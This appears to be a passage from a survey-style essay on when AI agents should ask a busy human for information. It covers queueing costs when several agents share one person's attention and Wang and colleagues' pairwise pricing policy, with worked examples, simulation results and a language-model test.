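Simulated users can make asking look less useful as well as more useful. The simulated person in *HiL-Bench* rejects a question that doesn't target a blocker, but a real colleague might see what the agent is missing and explain it. Real people also volunteer information, while the simulated users in *PrefDisco* and the tests of Pep are designed not to.

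Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use one language model to play the user and a different one to predict the replies, which makes the simulated user harder for the agent to predict. The two models may still share assumptions about people, because developers train language models on much of the same text.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from simulated people and was then tested with real ones. Participants preferred its personalized replies to generic ones in 62% of comparisons (chance would be 50%). They also liked replies that left them in control, for example by asking before acting. But these were short written scenarios, and people who like being asked a question in one of them may feel differently after many questions in one afternoon.

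## Several agents sharing one person's attention

A person who oversees several agents can get many questions in one afternoon even if each agent asks only once. Wang and colleagues give an example of two programming agents that have stopped to wait for answers from the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

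When agents share a person, each answer delays the others. Suppose three agents are idle until they get their answers, and every answer takes five minutes. If a fourth agent's question goes to the front of the queue, it takes five minutes of the person's time and adds five minutes of idle time for each of the other three agents, 15 in total. If the queue had been empty, the question would have delayed no other agent. Most of the models so far have used a fixed cost per question, which leaves out this delay.

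Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, make the same argument about teams of experts who check the decisions of automated systems such as fraud detectors. Their term for the delay that one more case imposes on the others is the "shadow price" of the team's capacity. They prove that as the backlog grows, the system should require a higher risk of error before passing on a case. But being selective can't stop the backlog from growing when too many cases really need an expert. If 12 such cases arrive each hour and the team can handle ten, the backlog grows by two an hour, whatever order the team works in.

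### Searching, working or asking

In Wang and colleagues' procurement model, each of the manager's purchasing agents lacks one specification. In each time period, an agent can search the old records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the specification, such as adding shipping to the suppliers' prices. It can also submit a question, which takes none of its time. The manager is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. A purchase is complete when the agent has finished its other work and has the specification from either the records or the manager.

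The model's four costs are w for each period a purchase is incomplete, c for each search, κ for each question an agent submits, and η for each answer.

The specification is in the records with probability p. If it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the sixth only 2%, because each failure makes it more likely that the specification isn't in the records.

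### When a single agent should ask

Suppose an agent has finished its other work. Delay and answers each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. If the agent has already asked, it should keep searching in periods when the manager is away as long as

q(k) · (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the amount in brackets, which covers the cost of the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. Here that amount is 3, so another search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%, which is true of the first five searches.

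Before the agent asks, a successful search also saves the submission fee, so a higher fee makes the agent search for longer.

| Submission fee | Failed searches before the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

At a fee of 1.5, the agent asks at once and searches while it waits. At a fee of 60, it makes a sixth search with a 2% chance of success, which it wouldn't make if it had already paid the fee.

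It seems natural that an agent with other work to do would be in less of a hurry to ask. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. In their example, a single search settles whether the specification is in the records, and the chance that it is there is 0.5. The submission fee is 1, and the other numbers are the same as before. The agent can search first and ask only if the search fails. Or it can ask at once, search only if the manager turns out to be away, and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. Their formulas give these expected costs:

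| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The extra unit of work adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first. The agent can't work while it searches, so if the search succeeds, which happens half the time, the agent needs another period to finish. If the search fails, the agent can work while it waits for the manager. The extra unit adds only 0.25 when the agent asks at once, because it causes a delay only if the manager is away in the first period and the search then succeeds. Otherwise the agent works while it gets or waits for the answer.

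The change also raises the manager's chance of having to answer from 0.50 to 0.75, while reducing total cost by only 0.05. The conclusion depends on the assumed costs. If an answer cost more than 1.2 instead of 1, the agent with one unit of work should search first as well.

Asking at once is worthwhile here only because the agent can withdraw the question. If it had to stop searching after asking, asking at once would cost 4.00 and searching first would cost 3.60, so it would search first. The option to withdraw lowers the cost from 3.60 to 3.55 and again raises the chance of an answer from 0.50 to 0.75. Faster completion saves 0.75 and fewer searches save 0.05, while submission fees rise by 0.50 and answer fees by 0.25.

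Both effects also appear when an agent can search repeatedly. Wang and colleagues computed optimal policies for many combinations of p, α and a. With repeated searches, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of settings. Being able to withdraw questions lowered the cost in every setting and also raised the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them. They conclude that a designer shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks. I agree, but these single-agent calculations all used the same four costs, so the percentages could be quite different for a manager who finds interruptions more disruptive.

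### Which question to answer first

With several agents, the exact calculation soon becomes too large. Researchers who study robot operators have faced the same problem. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) considers a fleet of delivery robots that sometimes get stuck and need a human operator. A robot with seven tasks ahead of it has 15 possible states, so four robots have about 50,000 joint states and 25 robots have about 10^29. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) proved that the related problem of scheduling one operator's help so that all the robots finish as early as possible is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems).

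Dahiya and colleagues avoid the joint calculation by looking at each robot separately. They apply a hypothetical penalty for every step in which the robot has an operator, and find the penalty at which help is only just worth having, called the Whittle index. If the index is 5 for one robot and 3 for another, a single free operator goes to the first. In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the average cost stayed within 13% of the optimum. The method requires the designer to know how likely each robot is to succeed or fail, with and without help.

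A robot stuck in a pothole can't free itself in this model, but an agent with a question may find the answer in the records while it waits. Wang and colleagues prove that in their model, no score calculated from each task alone always picks the right question. Their example has three purchases:

| Purchase | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the specification is in the records |
|---|---|---|
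| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The manager is always available, the agents have no other work, and one search settles whether a specification is in the records. A search costs 0.01, and a question costs 0.10 in total if the manager answers it.

Suppose there are only A and B. If the manager answers A while B's agent searches, the first period costs 5 for delay, 0.10 for the question and 0.01 for the search. B's search fails 90% of the time, which adds another 1.10. The total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If the manager answers B while A's agent searches, the total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10, or about 6.14. So the manager should answer A first.

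Now add C, which only the manager can settle. The first period costs 5.61 whichever question the manager answers first. If the manager starts with A, C will remain, and there is a 90% chance that B will too. Finishing B and C costs 2.20, and finishing C alone costs 0.60, so the expected total is 5.61 + 0.9 × 2.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 7.65. If the manager starts with B, there is a 75% chance that A's agent will find its own answer, leaving only C. Finishing A and C costs 5.20, so the expected total is 5.61 + 0.25 × 5.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 7.36. The manager should now answer B first.

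Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score based on each purchase alone would rank them the same way in both cases and be wrong in one. But such reversals are rare. In about 4,000 random sets of three tasks, the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of cases and changed the best decision in only 0.8%. A ranking based on such scores could still be very good, even though the proof shows that it can't be perfect.

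### Putting a price on attention

Wang and colleagues replace the ranking with prices for pairs of tasks. Let V_i be the lowest expected cost of task i if it had a person to itself, and V_ij the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they shared one. The pairwise price of attention is the extra cost of sharing:

Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j

Suppose two agents have no other work and nothing left to search, and each period of delay loses one agent 4 and the other 1. If the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

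The estimated cost of a whole set of tasks is the sum of the single costs and the pairwise prices:

V ≈ Σ V_i + Σ Δ_ij

The single costs for A, B and C are 4.10, 1.10 and 0.60. The pair A and B adds 0.90, and each of the other two pairs adds 0.50, so the estimate is 7.70. The true optimum is 7.36.

Their Pairwise Coordination Policy uses this estimate as follows:

1. It computes the costs of single tasks and of pairs, which are small enough to solve exactly.
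2. In each period, it considers possible plans. A plan covers which question to submit, which one the person should answer if available, and whether each agent searches or works.
3. For each plan, it adds the immediate cost to the average estimated cost of the situations that could follow.
4. It carries out the cheapest plan and repeats the process in the next period.

The policy makes the right choice in the three-purchase example despite the inaccurate estimate. Once the manager has answered one question, at most two purchases remain, and the estimate is exact for two.

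When agents have to account for the attention they take from one another, they also search more before asking the person. A successful search leaves the person free to answer other agents, so it can be worthwhile even if it takes more effort than it saves the agent doing it. An agent that considers only its own task will skip such searches and ask too often.

Wang and colleagues prove that the pairwise policy never costs more than twice the optimum when no search can still succeed, so that every remaining question must go to the person. Tasks can't finish before the agents have done their other work, and the person can't answer more than one question per period. Each of these limits sets a minimum cost for any policy, and the pairwise policy's cost is at most about the sum of the two minimums. There is no such general guarantee while searches can still succeed. Individual cases can be tested,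 but the test takes about as much computation as solving the problem exactly.

Looking only at pairs of agents can also miss a problem that affects larger groups. Suppose 12 agents each have nine periods of other work, and the person is always available. Any two questions can wait until shortly before that work ends, so until then, comparing any two agents shows no loss from waiting. But answering all 12 questions takes 12 periods. A version of the policy that postponed questions whenever two plans looked equally good had a total loss of 163, compared with an optimum of 114. The standard version answers a question when plans are tied, which is optimal here.

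### Simulated tasks and a test with language models

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, which were small enough for them to compare the policy with the exact optimum. They also tested a version that plans as if each task had its own person, and three simple rules. The first rule is to ask about the most urgent task first, without ever searching. The second also skips searching but asks in random order. In the third, each agent finishes its other work, searches once, and asks if the search fails.

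| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Saving from using pairwise prices instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise prices | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Ignores sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always asks, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Always asks, random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |
| Works, searches once, then asks | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |

Most of the 18% to 31% savings over the simple rules come from a good balance of searching, working and asking on each task separately, rather than from pricing shared attention. The version that ignores sharing is already within 1.24% of the optimum on average. For three or four tasks, the pairwise prices add only about 1%, though they help more when searches use more resources and as the number of tasks grows. In simulations of larger sets, the saving over the version that ignores sharing rose from 2.3% with four tasks to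 12.1% with 48, and the person had to answer about five fewer questions per set of 48.

In a second test, GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the tasks. Each agent had four suppliers and had to choose the cheapest one that could deliver in time, without knowing the limit on delivery time. A search returned six documents, such as drafts, outdated versions and requirements for other purchases, and they included the binding limit only if the search succeeded. The policy decided when to search, work or ask. A script played the person and always gave the correct limit. The test covered four settings, with ten sets of four tasks in each.

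| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise prices | Ignores sharing | Always asks | Searches once, then asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in three of the four settings and tied for the lowest in the fourth. Its advantage over the version that ignores sharing was largest when the person was rarely available and searches had a high cost. In that setting it reduced the cost by 11.2% on average, but the standard deviation across the ten sets was 27.2%. That gives a standard error of almost nine percentage points, so these runs alone can't establish a reduction. The model's prediction of a 9.4% reduction, based on thousands of simulated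 sets, is better evidence.

The agents made no mistakes in any of the four settings. They chose the right supplier all 640 times, recognized all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents without the binding limit, so the test followed the model exactly. It shows that a current language model can carry out these steps reliably when the documents are clearly labelled, but it doesn't test the model's assumptions about people.

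### Guesses, wrong answers and busy people

Agents in this model never act on a guess, so they ask too many questions when people are busy and mistakes are easy to fix. Suppose a person is available a quarter of the time, each period of delay adds a loss of 1, and a question adds 0.6 in total if the person answers it. An agent with nothing else to do then has an average loss of 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 when it waits for an answer. If it could finish at once on a guess that was right 70% of the time, and repairing a wrong guess added 6, its average loss would be 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8, and the person would be free for the other agents.

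Electric Elves, an older system described in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), let software agents stop waiting for a user's reply and decide for themselves. The agents helped researchers with tasks such as rescheduling meetings. An agent that asked whether its user would be on time and then waited for an answer could leave everyone else at the meeting waiting too. Each agent therefore planned a sequence of steps, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting if no reply came, and eventually making the decision itself. The system ran for more than six months and made thousands of such decisions. Some users wanted more control, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests similar rules for modern agents, provided the rules consider whether an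 action is reversible and whether the person is likely to be available.

Wang and colleagues' model also assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. A manager with ten questions waiting may well answer the last few carelessly. If so, a long queue both delays the answers and makes them less valuable, so the pairwise prices are too low.

The policy also needs estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong estimates, its average cost rose from 0.10% above the optimum to at most 0.74% above. The worst single case, 10.3% above, occurred when the estimate of the person's availability was 20 percentage points too low. With that error, the version that ignored sharing did better on average. The advantage of accounting for sharing is therefore small enough that a moderate error about availability can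 cancel it.

Real availability also comes in stretches. Many people ignore their agents for an hour and then answer everything at once, whereas the model treats each period independently and allows one answer per period. For these people, having questions ready when they start answering matters more than which question comes first.

The model also treats each missing specification as separate, so an answer helps only one task. Vats and colleagues' robot planner, by contrast, counted an answer's value for all remaining tasks. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that call on remote supervisors and use the supervisors' interventions to improve the whole fleet's behavior. In simulations with 100 robots, its method of assigning supervisors achieved up to 8.8 times the "return on human effort" of the alternatives. A system that weighed a question only by the delay its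 answer causes today would undervalue an answer that prevents ten questions next week.
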